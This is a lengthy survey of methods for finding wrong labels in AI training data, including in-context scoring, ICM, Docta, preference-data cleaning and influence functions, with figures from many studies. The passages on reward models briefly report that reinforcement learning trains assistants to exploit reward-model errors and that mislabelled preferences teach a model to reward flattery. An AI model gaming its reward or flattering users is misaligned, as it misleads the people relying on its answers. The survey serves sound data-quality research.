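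In practice, the search needs more than one step per label. Wen and colleagues counted an average of 2.0 steps on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K when they labelled 128 examples. Repeating the search from several random starts, as Mahbub and colleagues do, multiplies the computation again.

Shrivastava and colleagues found this much computation prohibitive. With Llama 3.1 70B on four H200 chips, ICM took hours to label 256 examples. Their simpler method, which puts the model's own predictions back into its prompt, labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up to 32. They don't give an exact time for ICM, but even two hours would be 28 seconds per example, compared with 2.4 seconds for the simpler method with the longer prompts.

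The gap widens as the dataset grows because the simpler method's prompts stay the same length. At these speeds, the simpler method would label 100,000 examples in about 67 hours. ICM would take about 35 years on the same hardware, even if its prompts did not grow.

### Replacing the prompt with fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues ran into the window's limits themselves, since only about 160 Alpaca examples fitted into their prompts. For longer and larger data, they developed a scalable version of ICM that uses fine-tuned models to predict the labels:

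1. The model labels every example without seeing any labelled ones.
2. Within each group of examples linked by a logical rule, the algorithm keeps the most confident label and changes any label that contradicts it.
3. It divides the dataset at random into parts called folds, keeping linked examples in the same fold.
4. For each fold, it fine-tunes a model on all the other folds, uses that model to relabel the fold, and repairs contradictions as in step 2.
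5. It combines the new labels, fine-tunes the model on all of them, and returns to step 3 for another round.

With ten folds, each round takes eleven fine-tuning runs, ten for the folds and one for the combined labels. An exact leave-one-out calculation would take 100,000 runs. (The paper's text gives the number of runs as the dataset size divided by the number of folds, but its algorithm trains one model per fold.) Wen and colleagues used this version to label 5,000 pairs of responses for a reward model, which scores answers for use in training. The reward model was based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and it did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

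The scalable version accepts all the new labels at once, whereas the original search tests each change and usually rejects those that lower the score. The scalable version also starts with a label on every example, which often caused the original search to get stuck. And because it relies on the most confident label in each group, one confident but wrong label can change several correct ones.

As written, the algorithm also leaks labels between rounds. Step 5 fine-tunes the model on all the labels, and the next round's folds start from that model. From the second round on, each model has already trained on labels for the fold it is about to relabel, so it may reproduce labels it has memorized. An auditor should start every fold from the original base model.

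To audit recorded labels, the auditor would skip the first two steps, run one round, and compare each recorded label with the prediction for its fold. This is essentially the cross-validation that confident learning uses, so the evidence on fine-tuned models applies, including the evidence that they tend to learn mistakes many annotators share.

Using folds also misses some contradictions. Examples linked by a rule always share a fold, so no model learns from one of them before predicting the other. Checking the logical rules directly is simpler for these examples. With ten folds, two conflicting examples that no rule links fall into different folds 90% of the time, but a single example among 90,000 will usually have little effect on a model's prediction.

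## When does a confident model flag the wrong examples?

An in-context score combines what the model learned in pretraining with what the labelled examples in the prompt suggest. If pretraining dominates, an audit flags labels that differ from those the model would predict without the examples. A mistake repeated throughout the dataset appears correct if the prompt dominates. Most of the evidence comes from studies of how well models predict labels when the examples in the prompt are wrong or unusual, and none of those studies used the predictions to search a dataset for errors.

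### The prior and the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the combination with Bayes' rule:

log odds with the prompt = log prior odds + evidence from the examples.

The prior odds are the ratio of the two labels' probabilities when the prompt contains no examples. The evidence grows with each example, but by less each time.

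Suppose the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.04 for the kitchen-knife request with no examples, which is a log odds of −4.6 bits. The auditor then adds four similar requests about blades, all labelled harmful. The figures for the two models in this table are invented.

| Model | Evidence from the four examples | Log odds of "harmful" | Probability of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly ignores the prompt | +0.8 bits | −3.8 bits | 0.07 |
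| follows the prompt closely | +8 bits | +3.4 bits | 0.91 |

An audit with the first model would flag the label, and an audit with the second would not. Which result is right depends on why the annotators chose "harmful". If company policy treats every question about blades as harmful, the first model flags a correct label. If the annotators misread the guidelines, the second model misses five wrong labels. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish a policy from a repeated mistake. The classifiers in the RVL-CDIP audit also missed repeated mistakes. ICM failed the sun-poem test because nothing in its prompt revealed the unusual rule.

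Scoring each label with and without in-context examples can help locate the problem. A label that is improbable without examples but probable with them fits the dataset's convention but not the model's prior. A reviewer should read such labels as a group and check the convention against the written guidelines.

Repeated mistakes may influence a model even more than the formula suggests. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, studied Jev, a commercial model that classifies text and returns a probability for each option. He fitted a simple model that adds each option's prior log-probability to a count of the examples with that label, giving similar examples more weight. This simple model correctly predicted that wrong labels reduce accuracy more when they all point to the same wrong option. But it predicted an extra loss of 6.7 percentage points, and the actual extra loss was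 13.2.

### How far do models follow wrong labels?

Early results suggested that the labels in a prompt hardly matter. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) tested six language models, each in two ways, on up to 26 datasets. Replacing the labels of the 16 examples in the prompt with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than 5 points. If this held generally, an in-context score would reflect little more than what the model would predict without the dataset's labels, in the dataset's format.

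In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the experiment but measured log-likelihood, which an audit also uses. They read the predictions for all the labels in a prompt from a single pass, a method that could also reduce the compute needed for large audits. For Llama 2 70B, random labels in the prompt lowered the average log-likelihood on all nine tasks, including by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.34 on hate speech. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect because they measured accuracy, which changes less than log-likelihood, and used short prompts and mostly small models.

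Swapping the labels is a harder test than randomising them. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues at Google gave models prompts with swapped labels, such as "negative" for every positive review and "positive" for every negative one. Measured against the true labels, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the swapped labels. Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings.

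Instruction tuning also made a difference. With all labels swapped, accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's base PaLM models but never fell below chance for the instruction-tuned versions. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a base model is better than an instruction-tuned one at picking up a dataset's conventions, and also more likely to accept its repeated mistakes.

Kossen and colleagues found that even large models predicted swapped labels better than chance but with less certainty than ordinary labels, and that adding examples to the prompt eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Correct labels may therefore score lower in a dataset that uses a label in an unusual sense than in other datasets, however many examples the prompt contains. A cutoff chosen on an ordinary dataset would then flag too many correct labels.

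Other studies differ on how easily models learn swapped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed them on only about half of the film reviews, which is no better than guessing. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting works very poorly with swapped labels and that fine-tuning does much better. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the tested models learned swapped labels from the prompt on some tasks. An auditor can measure how much the prompt's labels affect the scores by scoring a sample of targets twice, once with the recorded labels in the prompt and once with those labels swapped. If the scores hardly change, they mainly reflect the model's prior.

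*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation for the effect of size. In the simplified transformers it analyses, small models use only the most important features of the examples, while large ones also use minor features, which carry more of the noise. The paper's experiments with Llama models fit this account, though its proofs cover much simpler systems.

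### Which wrong labels do the most damage?

Bodner tested Jev with prompts that each included similar labelled examples from a pool. When 30% of the pool's labels were wrong at random, accuracy fell by 3.9 points. When each wrong label instead came from one of the three classes most similar to the true one, which is the kind of mistake human annotators tend to make, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, and six other commercial models lost an average of 12.6. Accuracy fell most where Jev was unsure to begin with, by 15.5 points when its top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 5.3 points when it was higher. Wrong labels in the prompt therefore distort the scores most on borderline items, where an auditor most needs help.

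The type of noise also matters in much simpler systems. Cheng, Yu and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear function from 100 numerical examples (*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2024). The transformers handled moderate random errors spread over all the answers, but did worse than simple baselines when only some answers contained large errors. Wrong labels in a real dataset look more like the second case, although these models never processed language.

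A prompt can also mislead a model when all its labels are correct. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, on tasks as easy as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Accuracy on the class missing from the prompt was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both classes. The largest model's accuracy on that class was 42% when one of the eight examples came from it and zero when none did. Standard corrections for label bias, which resemble the null prompt, still left a gap of 40 points.

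One-sided prompts are common in safety data. If 95% of requests are harmless, a random prompt of eight examples has a 66% chance of containing no harmful ones, and a prompt of 32 has a 19% chance. Without any harmful examples in the prompt, correct "harmful" labels would get very low scores. Choosing equal numbers of each label avoids the problem if the dataset contains enough harmful examples.

### Three tests of unsupervised labelling

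Canavan and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters label data without any correct labels for the task. Some methods prompted the models with no examples, randomly labelled examples, or their own earlier predictions. The last of these is a simpler alternative to ICM, which was not tested. Other methods used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Most of the probes learned without labels, but one learned from an easy labelled dataset about which of two numbers is larger.

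The first test added features that might influence the model more than correctness does. For each GSM8K mathematics problem, the methods chose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

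A more realistic version of the problem appeared in LIAR, a collection of statements from a fact-checking website. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles of probes built from the directions in which the model's activations varied most. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in a set of news comments, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as closely.

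The second test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones, given training sets with different shares of safe sequences. When 99% or 100% of the training set was safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and the imbalance could not affect it because it did not use that training set. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, although other methods could reach 0.75 after training on a balanced set.

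Even these results may be somewhat inflated. A weaker model had written part of 58% of the safe sequences but none of the malicious ones, so differences in style could have made the two groups easier to separate.

Two kinds of unsupervised probe did at least about as well as with a balanced training set when every mathematics solution in the set was wrong, but they did much worse when every solution was right.

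The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the claims. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% would mean that both kinds of item had the same spread of scores. Every method that worked without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A method can therefore do well on answerable questions and still give confident scores to claims that have no correct answer.

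### Do these failures carry over to existing labels?

An audit has an advantage over these methods because its prompt contains the dataset's recorded labels. If the annotators judged statements by their accuracy, the prompt will include true and false statements from both the left and the right, which is evidence that the labels don't depend on political leaning. Kossen and colleagues showed that models can learn from labelled examples in the prompt even when pretraining can't help. In one test, models learned to tell which of two people had written a private message. The first failure should therefore be milder in an audit, unless the annotators were swayed by the same feature. If they also tended to mark the professor's answer as correct, the prompt would strengthen the model's bias.

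Recorded labels are less useful for correcting class imbalance. A set of 3,000 command sequences that is 99% safe has only about 30 malicious examples, and annotators may have labelled some of those as safe. Copying the malicious examples into every prompt would balance the labels but wouldn't show the model any other kinds of attack.

Overconfidence probably also affects which examples a model flags. A dataset that labels every political claim "correct" or "incorrect" gives the model no example of an undecided answer, so about half of the labels could look like errors if the model's political leaning differs from the annotators'.

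These are inferences, because nobody appears to have repeated the tests on a dataset with existing labels. The probes also resemble in-context scoring less than the prompts do. But Canavan and colleagues warn that without some checked labels, an auditor may never notice that a method has failed, and this warning applies directly.

### Rare examples, dialects and minority views

A model may flag a rare but correctly labeled example, such as a review that praises a horror film for being unbearable to watch. The person checking it then sees a label that fits the guidelines and an alternative that fits most of the dataset. The score alone can't show that the label is right, because unfamiliar text can lower the score as much as a wrong label does.

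Testing whether an example makes the checked labels of other examples less probable may not show whether it is wrong either. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that replacing ordinary film reviews in a prompt with altered but correctly labelled ones consistently lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of a prompt with no examples.

Deleting every example whose label differs from the model's prediction does not seem to help either. Bodner did this using Jev's predictions without examples, and accuracy did not improve. Deleting correct examples can lower accuracy, especially when few similar ones remain. In a test that began with three correct examples in the prompt, removing the last remaining one lowered accuracy by 10.1 points more than removing the second. A reviewer should therefore keep a rare example if the guidelines support its label, and look for more like it.

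The model might flag many posts written in one community's minority dialect that annotators marked as harmless but the model classifies as toxic. A reviewer who doesn't know the dialect and reads the posts one at a time could easily agree with the model. If both the annotators and the model misread harmless slang as abuse, the wrong labels would get high scores and the reviewer would never see them.

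No published study appears to have tested in-context error scores on minority dialects, so no remedy has been tested either. It would make sense to compare how often the audit flags each group's posts, have people who know the dialect read a sample of flagged and unflagged posts, and add correctly labelled posts in that dialect to the prompt.

The LIAR result suggests a similar check for political viewpoints. If most of the flagged "true" labels belong to statements from one political side, the flags may reflect who made the statements rather than whether they are true. The imbalance could also come from the annotators, so someone still has to check the statements.

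### Ambiguous items

The third test shows that a model can be confident about an ambiguous item, even though such an item should score near the middle. The reviewer then sees a strong suggestion to change a label that many competent readers would defend. If the model suggests a different label for similar items, the review will make the labels less consistent.

Canavan and colleagues tried one solution as an upper limit on performance. They trained a probe on correct labels and gave the political claims a target halfway between true and false. This separated confident scores from uncertain ones well. In prompts, they labeled the political claims "indeterminate". Both methods require someone to identify the undecidable items first, which is much of the work the audit was supposed to save. A practical version would have several people label a small sample, mark the items they disagree on as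 indeterminate, and include some of these in the prompt.

### Memorised labels

If a model has memorised a text with its wrong label, the label gets a high score, so the error will probably not be flagged. Unlike a repeated mistake in the prompt, this problem may remain when the examples are changed. It is also hard to spot by comparing scores with and without examples, because a memorised label and an obviously correct one can both be probable either way.

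Rewording an example might show whether the model is confident because it remembers the text. If a model gives a film review's recorded label a probability of 0.95, but only 0.10 after the auditor rewords the review without changing its meaning, the model may have remembered the original wording. The auditor could also use a model trained before the dataset's release. Nobody appears to have measured what fraction of wrong labels either approach finds. Methods that detect whether a model saw a dataset in training can warn of the risk, but they don't identify which labels are wrong.

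### What ensembles and trusted labels can fix

Averaging over several prompts does not remove a single model's prior. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined up to 256 probes, hoping that some would track the truth even if the most prominent one tracked something else. These ensembles were sometimes better, as on LIAR, but none did consistently well across the three tests. Combining different models may help more, as it did for Nahum and colleagues, unless the models learned the same bias from similar training data.

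A small set of trusted labels gives the auditor information that doesn't depend on the model or the doubtful annotations. The simplest way to use these labels is to fill the prompt with checked examples, so that the prompt no longer repeats the dataset's mistakes. But a few dozen examples will rarely cover unusual cases.

*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* tests a more elaborate approach. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to read ten labelled texts at once and write out corrected labels, using a clean tenth of each training set (several hundred examples). They created the errors by changing labels at random. The table compares the share of correct labels before and after correction.

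| Wrong labels added | Correct before | Paraphrase detection, after | Five-level film ratings, after | Hate speech, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.3% | 67.3% | 95.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 86.1% | 65.2% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 83.8% | 62.4% | 94.1% |

At an error rate of 10%, the method produced almost no net gain on paraphrases and changed many correct film ratings to wrong ones, since "good" and "great" are easy to confuse. It helped most when the labels were very noisy. The hate-speech figures may overstate how well the method works, because one of the two search methods used to choose examples mostly returned tweets without hate.

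More accurate predictions did not guarantee more accurate labels. Correcting the labels in the prompt raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on film ratings from 47.2% to 49.5%, averaged over all noise levels, but at realistic error rates the corrections made those labels less accurate. As with ICM, an auditor should treat the corrections as suggestions.

Human checks are safer but fix only the labels that people look at. In Bodner's study, checking a random tenth of a noisy pool of examples recovered 0.7 points of accuracy. Checking the tenth that the search most often put into prompts recovered 1.0 points, a difference too small to show that the second method was better.

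## How reliable is the screening of preference and harmlessness labels?

Preference and harmlessness labels are hard to audit because competent people often disagree about them. Errors in these labels also matter more than errors in film review labels because they can change how an assistant behaves. The main studies of these labels draw their evidence from text embeddings, trained reward models and models asked for a verdict, and none uses in-context log-likelihood.

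### How a wrong label reaches the assistant

Errors in harmlessness labels have their simplest effect through classifiers, which developers train on these labels to filter training data or to block requests and answers. If annotators marked insults without swear words as harmless, the classifier learns to let such insults through.

Preference labels usually act through a reward model, which gives each response a number. For each pair of responses, its training loss is

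loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the model already gives a good answer a reward of 2 and a bad one a reward of 0. If the annotator chose the good answer, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator chose the bad one by mistake, the loss is 2.13, and the pair pushes the rewards in the wrong direction about seven times as hard as a correct label would push them in the right one. A single mistake hardly matters among thousands of pairs, but many mistakes in favour of flattering answers teach the model to reward flattery.

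Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that get high rewards. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, point out that this amplifies the reward model's errors, because the assistant learns to exploit them. They trained reward models on safety data with artificial label errors, then used them to train Qwen2.5 7B. With an ordinary reward model, Qwen answered 72.7% of one set of harmful requests safely, and 21.7% of a harder set. With a reward model designed to ignore suspicious labels, it answered 74.5% and 26.8% safely. They did not compare these results with training on clean labels, so the label errors could have done more harm than these differences show.

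Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but a response's reward depends on how much more probable the response has become since DPO training began. A wrong label therefore directly makes the worse response more probable relative to the better one. Developers often fine-tune the assistant on the chosen responses first, as Yeh and Li (2025) did in *Clean First, Align Later*. If a label is wrong, this step also teaches the assistant to imitate the worse response.

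### Comparing harmlessness labels with their neighbours

The best-known audit of harmlessness labels is *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICLR 2024. It uses 11 datasets built from five sources. Seven come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, with one dataset for each kind of abuse, such as insults or threats. The other four come from BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which contain chatbot answers with safety labels, and from two Anthropic datasets. One Anthropic dataset records which of two conversations is more harmless, and the other contains conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

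Their tool, Docta, needs neither a trained classifier nor a language model's likelihoods:

1. It computes an embedding for each text and finds the texts with the most similar embeddings.
2. It scores each label by how well it agrees with the labels of these neighbours.
3. It counts how often a text and its two nearest neighbours have each combination of labels, such as safe, unsafe, unsafe. On the assumption that all three have the same true label, these counts show how often annotators mislabel each class.
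4. Within each class, it changes the labels with the lowest scores, up to the estimated number of errors.

Docta changed 6.16% of the labels on average, from 2.22% for obscenity to 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data.

The two highest figures are partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. They split each of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs into two separate conversations and labelled the better one harmless, even if both were harmful. A BERT classifier trained on these labels was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. When they kept the pairs together, Docta flagged only 5.4%. In the red-team data, where Docta flagged 12.36%, they gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation. One exchange labelled harmful consists of "I just need help coming up with a plan" and a friendly offer of help. Docta changed the label to harmless, which is reasonable, but the original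 annotators may never have judged that exchange by itself.

### Were the flagged labels wrong?

To check Docta's changes, annotators reread 1,000 comments whose toxicity labels it had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They found 415 errors in the first group and 189 in the second. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Docta detected 68.7% of the errors, but flagged comments made up half of this sample and less than 5% of the dataset. If we weight the two groups by their real sizes, about 20% of all labels are wrong and Docta finds only a tenth of them.

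The screening's precision was 41.5%, so changing all 1,000 flagged labels automatically would have corrected 415 and introduced 585 errors. Annotators agreed with only 38% of the changes from non-toxic to toxic, but with 75% of the changes from toxic to non-toxic.

A second check gave a much better result. A human annotator labelled 200 examples from each of three datasets after reading explanations from two versions of ChatGPT. Measured against the annotator's labels, Docta raised the accuracy of the toxicity labels from 91.0% to 95.3%, with similar gains on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. This is hard to reconcile with the first check, because Docta changed only 4.8% of the toxicity labels, so a gain of 4.3 points would require about 94% of its changes to be right. The second sample was small, and ChatGPT's explanations may have influenced the annotator.

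Training on the changed labels improved most of the classifiers. The table shows F1 scores for toxicity and accuracy for harmlessness pairs.

| Model and task | Test examples | Original training labels | Changed training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, toxicity | original or changed labels, matching the training data | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| BERT, toxicity | only those whose label Docta kept | 72.5 | 74.3 |
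| BERT, toxicity | the 2,000 comments in the first check | 47.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2, harmlessness pairs | original or changed labels, matching the training data | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2, harmlessness pairs | only those whose label Docta kept | 70.2 | 72.2 |

The comparisons with matching labels are too favourable, because Docta also made the test labels more predictable. On labels that it did not change, the gains were only about two points. The gain on the human-checked comments is more convincing, but some of it may be because Docta mostly changed labels to "toxic", and the F1 score tends to rise when a model finds more toxic comments.

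### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Yeh and Li compared 13 methods of cleaning preference pairs on four datasets. Two methods remove or flip the pairs in which GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher. Another two train eight reward models on the dataset itself and remove or flip the pairs in which the chosen response has the smallest advantage. Four remove or flip the pairs in which either a majority or all of six publicly available reward models score the rejected response higher. The remaining five select prompts by their topics or use instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a perplexity ratio that Ming Li and colleagues introduced.

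They then trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO. The table shows the average reward for each trained model's answers, as scored by a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. HH is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and PKU is PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o verdict, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
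| smallest reward advantage, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the reward models rejected gave the highest reward on all four datasets. GPT-4o also rated the resulting answers at least as good as the original model's in 65% to 77% of cases, although another method did better by this measure on three datasets. When Yeh and Li repeated the test with four other base models, removing these pairs always raised the reward on HH and PKU. Across all five models, it raised the reward for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

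Removing pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt. It also doesn't help when both responses are harmful, because even a correct label would train the assistant on harmful content.

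Of the 13 methods, only the IFD methods use likelihood, and none puts labelled examples in a prompt. The IFD methods also measure something different from an in-context score. The "difference" version removes pairs in which the prompt makes the chosen response much more predictable than the rejected one, but those labels would rank as the least suspicious in a likelihood audit. The mixed results of these methods therefore don't show how well in-context scores would work.

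The winning method may also have an advantage, because reward models did both the voting and the main evaluation, and they may share preferences. More importantly, nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the benchmark can't measure recall or the false alarm rate, as Yeh and Li acknowledge.

To try in-context scoring on preference data, an auditor would put labelled pairs in the prompt and score the recorded choice for a new pair. The work on ICM suggests that a base model can predict preferences this way. Models often favour a response because of its position, so the auditor should score each pair in both orders and average the results.

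### Tracing harmful feedback with influence functions

An influence function can show which preference labels make a reward model worse at predicting a small set of trusted choices. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's dataset. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers in another. They then trained Llama 3 8B as a reward model on the altered data and ranked the pairs by how much each increased the loss on the trusted choices.

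The influence-function ranking had an AUROC of 0.80 for the length errors and 0.71 for the flattery errors. Other scores, including the reward model's confidence in each label, reached about 0.6. This supports the idea that a trained model's likelihoods are weak at exposing errors biased in the same direction. At the same false positive rate, influence functions also found more of the errors than GPT-4o's verdicts, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for flattery.

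Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled pairs as examples, but using up to 50 of them did not improve the results. Of these studies, this one comes closest to in-context auditing of preference labels, although it used the models' verdicts instead of log-likelihoods. Both models had already been trained as assistants, so a base model might learn more from the examples.

The method also found errors in the original labels. Human reviewers read 100 random pairs and the 100 pairs that most worsened predictions on a trusted set of short, helpful answers.

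| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Reading the suspicious pairs was therefore more than three times as productive as reading random ones, though over half of them were not errors.

The trusted pairs determine which errors the method can find. As few as 50 were enough when they came from the same dataset and illustrated the right preference. When they came from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUROC fell to 0.62. An auditor who doesn't suspect a bias towards long answers may not think to collect short answers. Computation is less of an obstacle, since compressed gradients let the researchers process 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours.

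In a simulation, Min and colleagues used influence scores to correct an annotator's priorities rather than individual labels. The simulated annotator, a non-expert, gave the wrong weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Adjusting these weights to fit 432 expert choices raised agreement with the expert's labels by 15.8%. Real annotators are less predictable than a set of weights, but the method suits mistakes that come from misunderstanding a guideline.

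### Why estimates of the error rate range from 1% to 48%

For some datasets, Pan and colleagues report much higher figures than Docta's average of 6.16%, and for PKU-SafeRLHF they report a lower one. Each figure is the share of examples that the confident-learning package cleanlab flagged. They report no human check of the flags.

| Dataset | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | cleanlab flags | 47.77% |
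| HH-RLHF | cleanlab flags | 38.97% |
| Anthropic harmlessness, split pairs | labels changed by Docta | 15.11% |
| Anthropic harmlessness, whole pairs | labels flagged by Docta | 5.4% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, 100 random pairs | errors found by people | 13%, plus 18% ties |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | cleanlab flags | 1.44% |
| SafeRLHF | labels changed by Docta | 4.46% |
| SafeRLHF, 200 examples | errors found by a person with ChatGPT's help | 8.5% |

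HH-RLHF is Anthropic's published dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Both datasets consist of comparisons between responses, but Pan and colleagues' method scores one response at a time. They don't explain how they turned the comparisons into labels for single responses. Their HH-RLHF data has 321,600 examples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the HH-RLHF training set, which suggests that they split each pair into a "good" response and a "bad" one.

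If so, the high rates are unsurprising. Suppose two answers are both excellent and the annotator prefers the slightly clearer one. The other is then labeled "bad", and no model could predict that label without seeing the pair. A classifier that guesses between two equally common labels disagrees with half of them, even if every annotator chose correctly. BERT's accuracy of 49.7% on Docta's split pairs shows the same effect.

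PKU-SafeRLHF labels how harmful each response is, which a model can often predict from the response alone. This may explain its low rate of 1.44%. But confident learning can also miss most of the errors when a model has learned them, as the RVL-CDIP audit showed, so the low rate is not evidence that nearly all the labels are correct.

A flag only means that a label differs from what a model or the neighbouring examples suggest. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, people confirmed an average of 51% of the flags from confident learning. That percentage can't be used to correct the figures above, because precision varies between datasets and flags don't show how many errors a method misses. Estimating an error rate reliably requires people to check a random sample, including examples that no method flagged.

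### One answer, two correct labels

Even a careful reader can't identify an error without knowing the labelling policy. In BeaverTails, Docta changed the label of an answer that explains how to siphon petrol from "unsafe" to "safe", and the label of an answer that recommends tools for picking locks from "safe" to "unsafe".

Suppose an answer is unsafe under company A's written policy if it explains a technique thieves commonly use, but unsafe under company B's policy only if the request shows an intention to harm someone or break the law. Neither user mentioned such an intention.

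| Answer | Original label | Docta's label | Correct for company A | Correct for company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| siphoning petrol | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| lock-picking tools | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

Under company A's policy, Docta corrected the lock-picking label and made the siphoning label wrong, and under company B's policy it did the opposite. Either way, the number of wrong labels stayed at one, though someone counting changed labels would conclude that two errors had been fixed.

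An in-context score has the same problem. The auditor can reduce it by starting the prompt with the written policy and examples that experts have labelled under that policy.

### Annotator disagreement or one fixed standard?

Disagreement is worth keeping mainly because it contains information. Civil Comments records what share of annotators considered each comment toxic. Zhu and colleagues labelled a comment toxic if that share reached 30%, and used a threshold of 10% for insults and threats. A comment that three out of ten annotators consider toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all ten do. An annotator who rereads the first comment may reject its label and agree with seven of the original ten. An auditor with the original shares could see that the comment is contested and would have less reason to call the label a mistake.

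The minority may also know something that the majority doesn't, such as what a phrase means to the group it targets. In preference data, forcing annotators to choose between equally good responses makes a tie look like a firm preference. In Min and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 18 of the 100 random pairs to be ties.

One argument for a single standard is that a filter has to allow or block each answer. If some annotators object only to swear words and others object to any hostility, the decisions of a filter trained on their labels will be hard to predict or explain. Some disagreement also comes from fatigue, carelessness or political bias, and keeping it preserves those mistakes. Collecting many opinions is also expensive. Jigsaw, which released the Civil Comments labels, paid 1.5 cents per judgement, so ten judgements on seven questions about two million comments would cost about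 $2.1 million.

A developer can keep every annotator's vote and still train on labels that follow one written rule. If the policy changes, the developer can apply a new threshold to the same votes instead of paying for new ones. This only works if the new policy depends on the same question the annotators answered. Votes on whether an answer about lock-picking is dangerous won't show whether the user intended to break the law.

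## Can screening find harmful examples and hidden signals?

A dataset with no wrong labels can still teach a model harmful behaviour or pass on a trait that no reader can find in the text. Most of the evidence on detecting these problems comes from fine-tuned models. A few methods use likelihood, but they put an instruction in the prompt instead of labelled examples.

### Improbable and harmful are different properties

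Here are two invented training examples for a chatbot, with invented perplexities for the answers.

| Request | Answer | Perplexity | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I need to tell my doctor about herbal supplements? | No, they're natural, so they can't affect your medicine. | 3 | yes |
| What would a lighthouse put on its CV? | Forty years of standing still in bad weather. | 40 | no |

The first answer repeats a common misconception in ordinary English, so a model predicts it easily. The second is safe, but hardly anyone has written it. An auditor who reads the least probable answers first would check the lighthouse answer and might never reach the one about supplements. Adding other examples to the prompt could make this worse, because if the dataset is full of bad medical advice, those examples make further bad advice more probable. The same problem arose with Qiu and colleagues' deceptive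 mathematics solutions, which individually looked more probable than honest ones.

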